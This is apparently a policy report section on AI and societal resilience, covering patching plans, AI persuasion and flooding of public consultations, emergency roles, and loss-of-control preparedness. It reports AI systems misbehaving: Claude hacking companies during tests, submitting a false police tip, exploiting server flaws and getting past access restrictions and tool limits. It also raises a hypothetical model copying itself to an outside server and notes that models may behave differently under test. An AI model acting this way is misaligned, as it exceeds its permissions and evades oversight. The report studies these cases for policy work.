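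Attackers have so far exploited few of the flaws that AI found. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI currently helps people find flaws more than exploit them. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 flaws whose discovery VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. These numbers can't show what would have happened if criminals had found the flaws first.

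Defenders therefore seem to gain before attackers do only where they can patch quickly, as browser makers can. A small water utility, where patching is slow, may learn of a flaw on the day it becomes public, the same day attackers do.

A better target would set which flaws to patch first as well as how quickly. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends choosing what to patch by whether attackers are using a flaw, how exposed the system is and what its failure would do to the organisation. A severity score alone doesn't measure any of these. Raieste and colleagues want each state to keep an authoritative list of flaws that attackers are using, with legal deadlines for fixing them. An overstretched utility could manage a short list far more easily than 10,000 new flaws a month. But nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will choose, so the list will always miss some.

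Better disclosure and patching would be worth having even without AI, because slow updates were a problem long before it. The case for a system that can handle 100 times the current volume of vulnerability reports depends on AI, because nothing else is likely to produce that many. Nobody has published an estimate of what such a system would cost.

### Two other plans for cyber defence

OpenAI published its action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, in April 2026, three weeks after Anthropic started Glasswing. The plan argues against restricting AI with strong hacking skills to a very small group of approved partners, because criminals will use whatever models they can get. OpenAI would give vetted defenders access in tiers, with stricter checks and monitoring for more powerful models. Many small hospitals and water utilities couldn't run such models themselves, so OpenAI expects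 to reach them through security companies and government programmes.

The plan also calls for a government-led hub where AI companies, cloud providers and others could share warnings in real time. The plan sets no target for handling or patching flaws. Giving more defenders an AI model would help them find more flaws, but judging by the 2026 figures, the shortage is in checking and fixing them. OpenAI says its models can also help with checking and fixing, which is plausible for an organisation that already has engineers to review the results.

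*National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* calls itself a doctrine, and it is closer to one than either company's list. Its ten authors include senior Estonian cyber security officials, two people from banks and a professor. Two others work for Nortal, the technology company that published the paper and whose customers include governments. The paper draws on Estonia's experience since a wave of cyberattacks hit the whole country in 2007.

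The doctrine sets out six policies in the order a state should adopt them. The state should first choose the functions that must not fail, then strengthen shared services such as digital identity and enforce minimum standards. Next, it should give defenders the legal power to act quickly, train the wider population, and tell the public promptly about attacks.

Raieste and colleagues call the functions at the top of the list the "Minimum Viable State". A function qualifies only if losing it for minutes or hours would directly threaten such things as life, public order or financial settlement, and if it cannot acceptably run at reduced capacity. This is much stricter than Norway's seven-day test. Hospital systems, water controls and core payments are on the list, while tax and benefits systems fall into a lower tier that can run badly for hours or days. Parliament would cap the list, because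 trying to protect every function equally would leave them all poorly protected.

For each function, the government would record what it depends on, who supplies it and what to use if the supplier fails. A hospital still couldn't repair a foreign AI model it relied on, but somebody would have to choose a substitute and practise using it. Raieste and colleagues argue that a fallback can't be relied on until it has been tested.

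Their best example of a backup working on a national scale is from 2017, when a flaw in the chips of Estonia's identity cards forced the country to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 of them. Public life carried on because people had other ways to prove who they were. This is only one case, and it had nothing to do with AI.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Raieste and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
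| Where to start | No order given | Give vetted defenders strong AI models | Choose what must not fail |
| Help for small operators | Engineers on site and shared security centres | AI tools through intermediaries | Basic tools, guidance and shared services |
| Time limit | Seven days to handle a reported flaw | None | 24 hours to disclose an incident |
| Publisher's interest | Sells AI models | Sells AI models | Nortal sells technology services |

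The Estonian plan is useful without AI, and most of it would have made sense in 2007. It includes no cost estimate, though some of it would clearly be expensive, such as a second identity system that costs money every year even when the first one works. The plan's argument for concentrating spending on a few functions is that a defender has to cover every way in when an attacker needs only one. The defender also can't make many mistakes, since wrongly blocking a connection might cut off a hospital. For a small country with a limited budget, that makes the Estonian order of priorities a better starting point than Anthropic's longer list. Measures from that list could then supply engineers, spare hardware and replacement programmes for the functions at the top.

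## How would it protect public debate, democratic institutions and jobs?

A public consultation can fail without anyone noticing, because letters keep arriving and officials keep publishing decisions, even if the decisions no longer have much to do with what people want. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes how AI could cause this. Its authors include the computer scientists Zhijing Jin, Stuart Russell and Bernhard Schölkopf, and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang. The draft treats government as a loop in which people send in votes, complaints and comments, institutions turn these into decisions, and the public reacts to the decisions. It identifies seven ways AI could weaken the loop.

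| Failure | What goes wrong | Main remedy proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | People who rely on similar models describe problems in the same way | Use several providers in public bodies and compare their answers |
| Belief reinforcement | A chatbot that aims to please hardens what its user already believes | Train models to disagree honestly and admit uncertainty |
| Congested bureaucracy | Cheap submissions swamp the staff who have to read them | Check that senders are real people, and consult citizens' panels |
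| Epistemic flood | Claims and fakes appear faster than anyone can check them | Build up public communication before a crisis |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can establish why an AI-assisted decision came out as it did | Keep a record of each decision and require human sign-off |
| Normative centralisation | A government that buys a model also gets its developer's values | Avoid dependence on one supplier, and let citizens help write the model's rules |
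| Power concentration | Institutions that no longer need people's work have less reason to listen to them | Limit what AI may do on its own in government |

Safer models would help with only some of these problems. A chatbot that never lies or insults anyone can still be used to overwhelm a ministry with polite letters. Safety training may even cause homogenisation, because it rewards uncontroversial answers.

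### Narrower debate and harder opinions

Suppose twenty organisations ask the same chatbot to draft their responses to a consultation on housing, and each time it treats the problem as a shortage of building land. Officials might mistake the responses for broad agreement, although all twenty organisations got the idea from one model.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research in which AI-written texts contained a smaller range of ideas than human ones. In another experiment, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated model moved towards its opinion. This is good evidence that AI can narrow the range of ideas and shift opinions, but it comes from individual texts and writers. Newspapers, rival parties and people who don't use chatbots also shape a whole country's debate.

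Reinforcement works on one person at a time. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. For such flattery to damage democracy, AI assistants would have to replace sources that used to expose people to disagreement and remember their users over long periods, and their makers would have to gain more from pleasing people than from correcting them. The paper that raises this concern sets out these conditions and accepts that earlier fears about "filter bubbles" on social media were exaggerated. Flattery by AI assistants is well documented, but its effect on a nation's politics is still speculative.

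### One long conversation, or eight weeks of hints

The evidence on deliberate persuasion is much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main design, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

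The AI systems moved people about 14 points further than the control chat did. The strongest human group, 56 elite debaters including four world champions, managed 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid preparation. Another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, did not clearly improve their results. But when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

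The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were very poor at sensing when their partner had made things up.

Most of the effect wore off. Among people surveyed again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

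These people had agreed to a conversation about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can persuade people who are using it for something else. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After the voters had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

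After eight weeks, the secret arguments had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Other participants used the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

Part of the reason is that the subject never came up for 40% of the people in the stealth group, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. But the rarity of persuasive conversations can't be the whole explanation, because people whose earlier chats offered the most openings had over twice as many of them as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

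Neither study measured votes in an election, where people have party loyalties and hear from rival campaigns that may have their own AI. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which they expected opinions to move easily, so they would expect a smaller effect in a heated election. But they also gave the chatbot mild instructions and did not train it to persuade, which a determined company could do.

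Their result is also consistent with the earlier hypothetical election, in which a chatbot swung the outcome by changing the votes of 1 user in 200. When they treated one of their questions as a ballot proposal, stealth persuasion shifted support by an estimated 1 percentage point, with a margin of error from -1.6 to 3.7. An effect of half a point is well within that range.

Even so, a campaign that draws people into long political conversations seems more dangerous than a chatbot that drops hints. Such conversations seem to be rare so far. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of American conversations with its Claude models in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

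To catch hidden persuasion, Velez and colleagues suggest outside audits of a chatbot's answers, much like the tests before polling day in the election example. This would be harder if the chatbot adapted its answers to what it remembered about each user, so auditors would need test accounts with different histories.

### Civil defence in the "cognitive" domain

A fake can do damage without changing anyone's opinion. In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, phone calls imitating President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters and urged them to save their vote for November. The calls displayed a local political official's number. They were cheap to make, but investigators in several states had to trace them. The case doesn't show how many people stayed at home, but it is strong evidence that checking a fake can cost far more than making one.

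The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, treats this problem as part of civil defence. Its *Civil Defence in Europe* (2026), produced with the Swedish Defence Research Agency, uses "cognitive" to describe how the public and its leaders make sense of events and decide what to do. Cognitive civil defence tries to make people harder to fool and to get accurate information to them early, whereas ordinary work against disinformation corrects particular claims.

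One method is "pre-bunking", or warning people about a manipulative technique before they encounter it. The American and British governments did something similar in 2022 when they released secret intelligence about pretexts that Russia might invent for invading Ukraine. Another method is to maintain several trusted channels, such as phone alerts, sirens and apps, so that officials can still reach people if one fails.

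The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 shows why speed matters. Within minutes, people online were blaming a Russian cyberattack, and CNN Portugal repeated the claim. According to IISS, the real cause was a shortfall in conventional power generation. The authorities couldn't have known that at once, but they could have told people that the cause was still unclear.

The national programmes in the report vary widely:

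- Sweden has re-established a Psychological Defence Agency, and France has an agency called Viginum that watches for foreign digital interference. Both aim to warn the public about influence campaigns early.
- Finland trains households to manage on their own for 72 hours, which keeps panic from overwhelming public services at the start of a crisis.
- Estonia teaches defence to 16- to 18-year-olds and sends alerts through an app.
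- Denmark added phone alerts to its 1,078 sirens in 2023 and created a ministry for societal security and preparedness the next year.
- Poland uses local volunteers in natural disasters and for border security.

Several of these would be useful in a flood or a power cut, whatever people believed about its cause. There is less evidence about effects on beliefs. IISS reports 505 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2024, involving 38,000 channels, but these figures don't measure how many people changed their minds. It accepts that a large Russian campaign that cloned trusted news websites may have failed to weaken international support for Ukraine. IISS also warns that even Sweden and Finland are struggling to put their plans into practice.

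### Protecting channels without policing opinion

IISS wants to "harden" the human mind against manipulation, and liberals have good reason to be uneasy about a state that tries to do this. Someone in government has to decide what counts as manipulation, and a minister could be tempted to include the opposition's campaign. Governments are already in dispute over this issue. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including election manipulation. In late 2025 the Trump administration called enforcement of the act censorship and barred prominent European disinformation researchers from the United States.

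The usual reply is that a state can protect channels and provenance (information about who made or sent a message) without regulating content. The authorities could then punish whoever forged the voice and phone number in New Hampshire without taking a view on whether people should vote in primaries.

Taiwan has tried something close to this. In 2024, when deepfake advertisements were impersonating public figures, the government brought together 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online discussion rooms. They wanted platforms held liable for unsolicited deepfakes, unsigned advertisements labelled, and services that refused to comply slowed down. A law passed with support from several parties, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year. This is a single before-and-after comparison, however, and some fraudsters may have switched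 to other methods.

The reply works well for forged senders, emergency alerts and audits of chatbots, but less well for pre-bunking, because an agency has to choose which stories and techniques to warn people about. Provenance rules can also expose anonymous critics of the government. They don't stop a campaign from lying under its real name, which matters because Hackenburg and colleagues found false claims so persuasive.

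A liberal state probably has to accept that last drawback and leave the response to journalists and political rivals. It can limit the risk from pre-bunking by teaching people to recognize general manipulation techniques, such as the false choice between two options, and by keeping the agency that does it at arm's length from ministers.

### Twenty thousand letters about gas heaters

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air pollution agency voted on rules that would have put fees starting at $100 on new gas furnaces and $50 on new gas water heaters. Staff had worked on the rules for nearly two years and expected them to prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. The board usually receives fewer than half a dozen public comments on an agenda item, but it received over 20,000 messages opposing these rules from CiviClick, a company that sells an AI-powered campaigning platform.

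The agency's security team contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the letters in their names. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* report, has a headline that overstates its evidence. Insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the board, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue, and the campaign's organiser listed almost 40 local governments among the opponents. It is also unclear what the AI did. CiviClick's chief executive described contacting over half a million people, so many of the letters may have come from residents who really objected. Five replies are too few to show how many letters were unauthorised. Even if they had been a random sample, the share could have been anywhere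 from about 15% to 95%. According to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), where "astroturf" means fake grassroots support, state lawmakers requested an official investigation in March 2026.

Most floods seem to have a more innocent cause, which is that AI makes complaining easier. Complaints to Britain's housing ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 last year, according to *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report. *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Guardian* report, describes complaints to British public bodies that are often ten times as long as they used to be. The longest known one runs to about 200 pages. Some cite foreign court cases that don't apply in Britain, but officials still have to read these complaints in case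 they contain a real grievance.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases from 11 countries. Submissions had become longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. The paper includes a case only if officials or another credible source had blamed AI, so it can't show how common such flooding is or how much of the increase AI caused. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed.

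The difference affects which response will work. Suppose a council receives 100 complaints a week and each takes an hour. If AI doubles the number of complaints and triples the time each one takes, the work grows from 100 hours to 600. A word limit that brought the time per complaint back to an hour would cut the work to 200 hours. A limit on how many complaints each person may send might do nothing if the extra ones came from people complaining for the first time.

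Every response also has a cost for people with a genuine case.

| Response | What it achieves | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | Makes mass submissions expensive | Poorer people give up, while a rich campaign can pay |
| Word limit or fixed form | Cuts reading time | People with complicated cases can't explain them fully |
| Identity check | Exposes letters in other people's names | Shuts out people without digital ID, and may deter those who fear reprisals |
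| Filing in person | Stops automated submissions | Excludes people who can't travel or take time off work |
| Sorting by AI | Copes with large volumes | A mistaken or biased filter can bury a valid complaint |
| Randomly selected citizens' panel | Is hard to flood, because the organisers choose the members | Most people with an opinion don't get a seat |

The easiest precaution for the air pollution agency would have been an automatic email asking each sender to confirm the letter. Officials could also have grouped the letters by argument and answered each argument once, since a consultation is meant to gather reasons, not count votes. But even if staff sort the letters well, elected board members will still notice that there are 20,000 of them.

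Confirming senders' identities isn't enough, because officials can no longer treat a long, well-written letter as a sign that the sender cares deeply about the subject.

One objection to planning is that institutions will adapt without it, as they did to the printing press and the internet. The cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected suggest that this is partly right. Governments have already responded in over half of them, mostly on a small scale, and measures such as fees have worked against earlier surges. But the quickest measures to introduce usually drive away poorer and less confident users. Better forms and identity systems can take years to build, so a government that waits for a surge will probably end up charging a fee. Schmitz and colleagues therefore want governments to check now which services are most exposed, starting with those that offer people money but have always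 been hard to apply to.

### Decisions that nobody can check

The two failures inside government occur after a complaint or application arrives. Suppose an AI system flags a family for a benefit fraud investigation and gives a reason. If a caseworker had done this, the family's lawyer could question her under oath. But nobody can yet reliably check whether the reason an AI system gives is the one that determined the result. The system may also handle millions of cases, and its developer may keep its workings secret.

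Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want public bodies to record the information the system used, the version of the model and the sources it consulted. Investigators could then change one detail, such as the family's postcode, and see whether the flag disappears. They also propose "Institutional Safety Levels", under which riskier uses of AI would automatically bring stricter duties. A court that went from using AI for research memos to using it for bail recommendations would have to tell defendants, give them a right of appeal, keep full records and have a person approve each decision.

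There is growing evidence that a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer, so this failure is one of the better supported of the seven. Human approval is the weakest part of the remedy, as Smuha's example of an overworked welfare official suggests.

Normative centralisation is harder to see. If a health ministry used a foreign model to draft guidance on assisted dying, the developer's rules would influence which arguments the draft presents as reasonable, although the country's voters had no say in those rules. Researchers have found that models reflect their makers' ideological commitments. But the claim that this shifts power away from elected governments rests largely on comparisons with GPS and the SWIFT bank messaging network, where the threat is that someone cuts off access.

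A ministry can also customise a model or run an open-weight one. Using several suppliers would make it easier to notice when one model's answers are unusual. Some developers and researchers have asked representative groups of citizens to draft a model's rules, and the resulting models were about as safe as the usual ones and less biased. A small country may find it easier to adopt rules written by such a group in its region than to train its own model.

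### When lost jobs become a safety problem

Job losses are normally a matter for employment policy. They could become a matter of societal safety if so many people lost their income that unrest disrupted essential services, or if the state could no longer pay for those services.

The tax problem can arise even if the economy doesn't shrink. In a hypothetical country, workers earn 600 billion a year and pay 30% in tax, while owners of capital earn 400 billion and pay 20%. The state collects 260 billion. If AI moves 100 billion from wages to profits, the state collects 250 billion. If the state also pays 50 billion in benefits to replace half of the lost wages, it is 60 billion worse off. Faster growth or higher taxes on profits could close the gap, but only if the profits remain taxable in that country.

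Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues support the political side of the gradual disempowerment argument with a comparison to oil states, which rely less on taxes from their citizens and tend to be less accountable. They also point out that the threat of unrest has sometimes forced the powerful to make concessions, so a doctrine that treated every protest as a danger could remove a check on power.

The evidence for all this is indirect. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite 2019 research which found that automation since the 1980s has increasingly replaced workers instead of making them more productive. That research predates today's chatbots, and such a trend doesn't show that AI would cause unrest or leave governments without money.

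The unemployment rate could also miss much of the damage. Suppose a country has a workforce of 100 million, of whom 4 million are unemployed, and AI then removes 1 million office jobs. If everyone who lost their job was still looking for work, unemployment would rise from 4% to 5%. If they all found warehouse jobs instead, the rate would stay at 4%, even though many would earn less and pay less tax.

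A government would learn more about AI's effect on jobs by tracking hiring, wages and tax receipts as well as the layoffs that companies blame on AI. Layoff counts leave out people whom employers never hired, and a company may prefer to blame AI when the real reason is poor sales. Even with all these figures, a government couldn't easily separate the effect of AI from that of, for example, higher interest rates.

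A government can prepare for a sharp fall in employment without settling its cause. Income support that expands quickly would help whatever the cause, and the government can work out in advance how to tax an economy in which wages matter less. The seven failures are little help with this planning, because none of the remedies that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose would replace lost wages or tax payments.

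## Who would do what before and during an AI emergency?

Jackson divides the work of preparing for AI incidents among five levels of society, drawing on Cold War civil defence and American preparations for terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. Roles need to be clear because spare relays, for example, are of little use if nobody knows who should install them.

| Level | Main duties | One concrete measure |
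|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Check important AI answers and limit what agents can reach | Keep some money in an account that no agent can touch |
| Firms | Restrict agents' permissions and plan for AI failures, including other firms' | Cap how many actions an agent can take per hour |
| Infrastructure operators | Watch for unusual agent activity and find causes quickly | Keep a way to run the system by hand |
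| State and local governments | Learn where local firms use AI and check their own legal powers | Rehearse AI incidents together with firms and utilities |
| National governments | Give everyone else reasons to prepare, and investigate what goes wrong | Set liability and insurance rules for AI incidents |

Jackson offers these as options and doesn't estimate their cost. The separate account is nearly free. If an agent empties someone's main account or causes the bank to lock it, that person can still pay the rent while the bank sorts out the mistake. A manual fallback similarly lets a power company keep operating, but the company has to maintain older equipment and keep its staff in practice for an emergency that may never happen. An operator that needs to cut costs will be tempted to let the fallback lapse.

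Jackson also wants the public to keep watch and report through a channel he calls "SeeSay4AI". He models it on the American "See Something, Say Something" campaign against terrorism, though he accepts that the tips from that campaign had limited accuracy and value.

### Why one careful firm may not be enough

In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed its customers' Windows computers, and staff had to repair the machines by hand. Jackson cites an estimated worldwide cost of about $13 billion. AI didn't cause the fault, but a misbehaving AI agent could spread damage the same way, through firms that trust one another's systems.

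Researchers who studied critical infrastructure after 2001 worried that firms wouldn't pay for protection if another firm's carelessness could still bring them down. Jackson expects the same weakest-link problem with AI.

In an example with invented numbers, firms A and B have AI agents that place orders with each other. Each year, an unprotected firm has a 20% chance of an agent failure that shuts down both firms and costs each 100. A second failure in the same year does no further damage. Protection costs a firm 18 a year and prevents failures that start inside that firm, but not failures that spread from the other. The table shows each firm's expected yearly cost.

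| | B buys protection | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys protection** | A pays 18, B pays 18 | A pays 38, B pays 20 |
| **A doesn't** | A pays 20, B pays 38 | A pays 36, B pays 36 |

If B buys protection, A should too, because its expected cost is 18 with protection and 20 without. If B doesn't, A does better without protection, at an expected cost of 36 rather than 38. Two sensible firms can therefore both stay unprotected and expect to pay twice as much as if they had both bought protection. The problem gets worse with more firms. If A had nine unprotected neighbours, protection would still cost it 18 but would cut its expected losses by less than 3.

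One remedy is for firms to agree to act together, and Jackson thinks regional or national governments could also take the lead. Liability rules could also help. If B had to pay for A's losses whenever B's agent alone caused the shutdown, protection would be the cheaper choice for B whatever A did. But a court would have to establish whose agent caused the shutdown, and B would need enough money or insurance to pay.

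Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. After the September 11 attacks, many people feared that insurers would stop covering terrorism because nobody could say how large or frequent future attacks would be. The United States eventually combined private insurance with government support for the largest losses. A similar arrangement would keep AI insurance available, though firms that expect a government rescue have less reason to be careful.

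A can also protect itself from B directly, for example by refusing orders beyond the first 50 an hour from any one customer's agent. If A's protection blocked outside failures as well as A's own, it would save A 36 a year even if B did nothing. The weakest-link problem is therefore a good reason for firms to spend on barriers against their neighbours as well as on controlling their own agents.

### A blackout, step by step

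Suppose a company's AI agent controls 300,000 electric car chargers, each of which draws 7 kilowatts. Its instructions are to charge the cars as cheaply as possible. One evening the price of electricity drops, and the agent switches on every charger within seconds. Demand jumps by 2.1 gigawatts, but the grid has only 1.5 gigawatts in reserve. Automatic relays cut power to several towns to stop the whole grid from failing. Ten minutes later the price rises and the agent switches all the chargers off, which leaves the grid with too much power, and then the price drops again.

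This would be a normal accident in Perrow's sense, with no attacker and no broken part. A cap of 10,000 chargers a minute would have spread the increase over half an hour, probably giving the grid's operator time to start other power stations.

The control room would detect the loss of balance within seconds but wouldn't know whether the cause was the agent, a failed power station or a cyberattack. Jackson points out that a blackout caused by AI might look like one caused by a thunderstorm, except that repair crews would find no trees on the lines. The charging company might notice nothing, because it would only see the agent saving money. Firms have missed more obvious problems. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that Anthropic's Claude hacked three companies during tests and that two of them didn't notice.

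*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a US law that would require AI providers to report an incident to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. Before releasing a frontier model, a provider would have to write a "national security case" setting out evidence that the model doesn't pose dangers such as helping an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case. Near misses would count, as they do in nuclear power and aviation.

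With this definition, a provider knows in advance what it will have to report. But a provider could reduce its reporting by making narrow claims, so the agency would need to check each case before relying on it. In the blackout, the charging company would probably be the first to trace the fault to the agent, but the duty to report falls on the provider of the model. Ortega acknowledges that customers and firms that build on a model may also need a way to report incidents. A 24-hour deadline is also much too slow to help the towns that lost power, though the report could warn the operators of other grids where companies use similar agents.

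Attribution would be easier if agents carried identification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes growing agreement on identity credentials for agents, which would work a little like number plates. But some popular agents ignore even the standard files that specify which parts of a website automated visitors may access. Most tools for monitoring agents also work only inside a single company's system.

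Uncertainty about the cause of an AI emergency can delay the response. RAND runs exercises in which participants play the National Security Council committee that recommends a US response to an AI crisis, and Jackson says problems with attribution have often hindered action. Some defences don't depend on attribution. For example, an operator that can tell agents' commands from human ones could block every agent on its network for an hour while people look for the one at fault.

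### Who may disconnect a data centre?

Suppose investigators trace the agent to a data centre. If the building were on fire, the emergency services might have clear authority to cut its power to protect their crews. Jackson expects that cutting off a data centre because it may house a harmful agent would be much more complicated, and urges state and local officials to find out what their powers are before they need them. Federal powers are also unclear. CNAS (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, says the US AI Action Plan leaves open questions about authorities.

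Other parties could stop the agent with less damage. The charging company can switch it off, the developer can suspend the company's access to the model, and the cloud provider can shut down the machines the agent runs on. The developer's and cloud provider's contracts probably allow this, but both may want proof before cutting off a paying customer in the middle of the night.

Responders could find it harder to identify the right system than to get permission to shut it down. One data centre may run AI for many firms, and its design makes it difficult to tell which customer's system is misbehaving. Jackson warns that unless responders and local AI firms have prepared, they might not be able to work out what to shut down in time, a weakness that RAND's exercises also revealed. They would then have to choose between leaving the system running and disconnecting every customer in the data centre,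 perhaps including a hospital that keeps its records there. Disconnecting everyone might still not stop the system, because cloud services often restart a customer's programs in another data centre when the first one fails.

Jackson therefore wants data centres to be able to map what is running and shut down one system at a time. Customers could also warn one another, since a misbehaving system may disturb others that share its computers.

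Legislators could decide in advance to give one official the authority to order a disconnection for a few hours, with a quick review by a judge and compensation for any firm that the official cuts off by mistake. Without such a rule, an official who fears a lawsuit may wait for better evidence while the damage spreads.

### Restoring power and finding out why

Stopping the agent would not by itself make the grid safe. If the company switches off the agent while the chargers are on, the chargers may stay on. They need a safe default, such as timers that start charging the cars at different hours of the night. The operator then has to reconnect the towns gradually, because heaters, fridges and cars will all draw power as soon as it returns.

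Recovery would also involve clearing what Jackson calls "information debris" from the power company's systems. Here that might include false demand forecasts and thousands of wrong bills. Emergency services would need a way to communicate that didn't depend on AI, in case the same incident disrupted their usual system.

After an emergency, the public would want to know what happened. Jackson counts a credible investigation as part of responding well, and recalls how badly the response to Hurricane Katrina damaged Americans' trust in their government. Ortega would give investigators extensive access to the model, including some access to its inner workings. The agency could then order all relevant AI providers to improve their safety and security procedures, even if only one of them had caused the incident.

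This would give one agency two jobs that the United States gives to separate agencies in aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules, so the investigators are free to criticise the regulator. An AI agency that had accepted a provider's national security case would be badly placed to investigate why that case was wrong.

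### When switching the agent off doesn't work

Somebody can stop the charging agent by switching it off, but in a loss-of-control incident, people might not be able to stop the system. The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. According to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), policymakers also don't share a usable definition of loss of control, even though the term appears in a California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

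Without an agreed threshold for an emergency, companies might respond to the same incident very differently. Suppose a developer finds that one of its models has copied itself to a rented server. One company might treat this as a routine bug that could wait, while another might call the government at once. If they had agreed that any unauthorised copy outside the developer's control for more than an hour was an emergency, neither would have to decide under pressure. Such a rule would sometimes cause false alarms, but a false alarm about one server would do little harm if the first response is only a phone call.

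Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write escalation rules and rehearse them regularly. They also want governments to consider mandatory reporting and to set up channels through which developers' employees can disclose risks without losing their jobs.

Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient, and warn that containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Developers could also miss early signs, because models may behave differently in tests than in use, and an open-weight model may have no developer monitoring it. Rehearsals are therefore most useful for incidents that people catch early.

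In 2026, the Singapore Consensus added societal resilience as a fourth pillar of AI safety research, alongside risk assessment, developing trustworthy systems and control. Its more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, said they made the change because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. They note that resilience improves with practice but that there are few opportunities to practise, and they want people to learn from near-term harms before larger ones arrive.

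### A false tip in Philadelphia

A small but real incident tested the reporting chain. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the tip form. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank.

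The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates that conversation to 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent the tip.

An ordinary precaution against junk messages, unrelated to AI, prevented the harm. The rest of the chain worked badly. The police had no reason to search their spam for messages from AI models, and they had nobody to trace because the fields were blank. They depended on Anthropic to discover what had happened and tell them.

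Ortega's 24-hour rule might not have helped. The 24 hours start when a provider discovers an incident, so the rule doesn't make discovery any faster. The proposal also covers only threats to national security from publicly deployed systems, and this was a false tip sent during a company's own testing. A threshold that high spares companies a lot of paperwork, but it would miss minor incidents that reveal a pattern.

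This case was part of a pattern. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unwanted behaviour by Claude: submitting sensitive forms, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, working around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool.

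Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases to be minimal, which is fair for a tip that nobody acted on. But a tip with a plausible name and phone number would have had a better chance of reaching a detective, and a few hundred such tips could have wasted weeks of police time.

Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It withheld the names of the organisations in its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This makes it harder for other public bodies to learn whether their websites have the same weakness. A confidential register could pass on the technical details without the names. The Singapore Consensus makes a similar case for shared incident reporting, and points out that competing aircraft manufacturers pool data on accidents.

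### Fitting AI into British emergency law

A country could write a separate emergency law for AI or adapt its existing one. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's general planning classifies AI security incidents alongside other national emergencies, and a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025.

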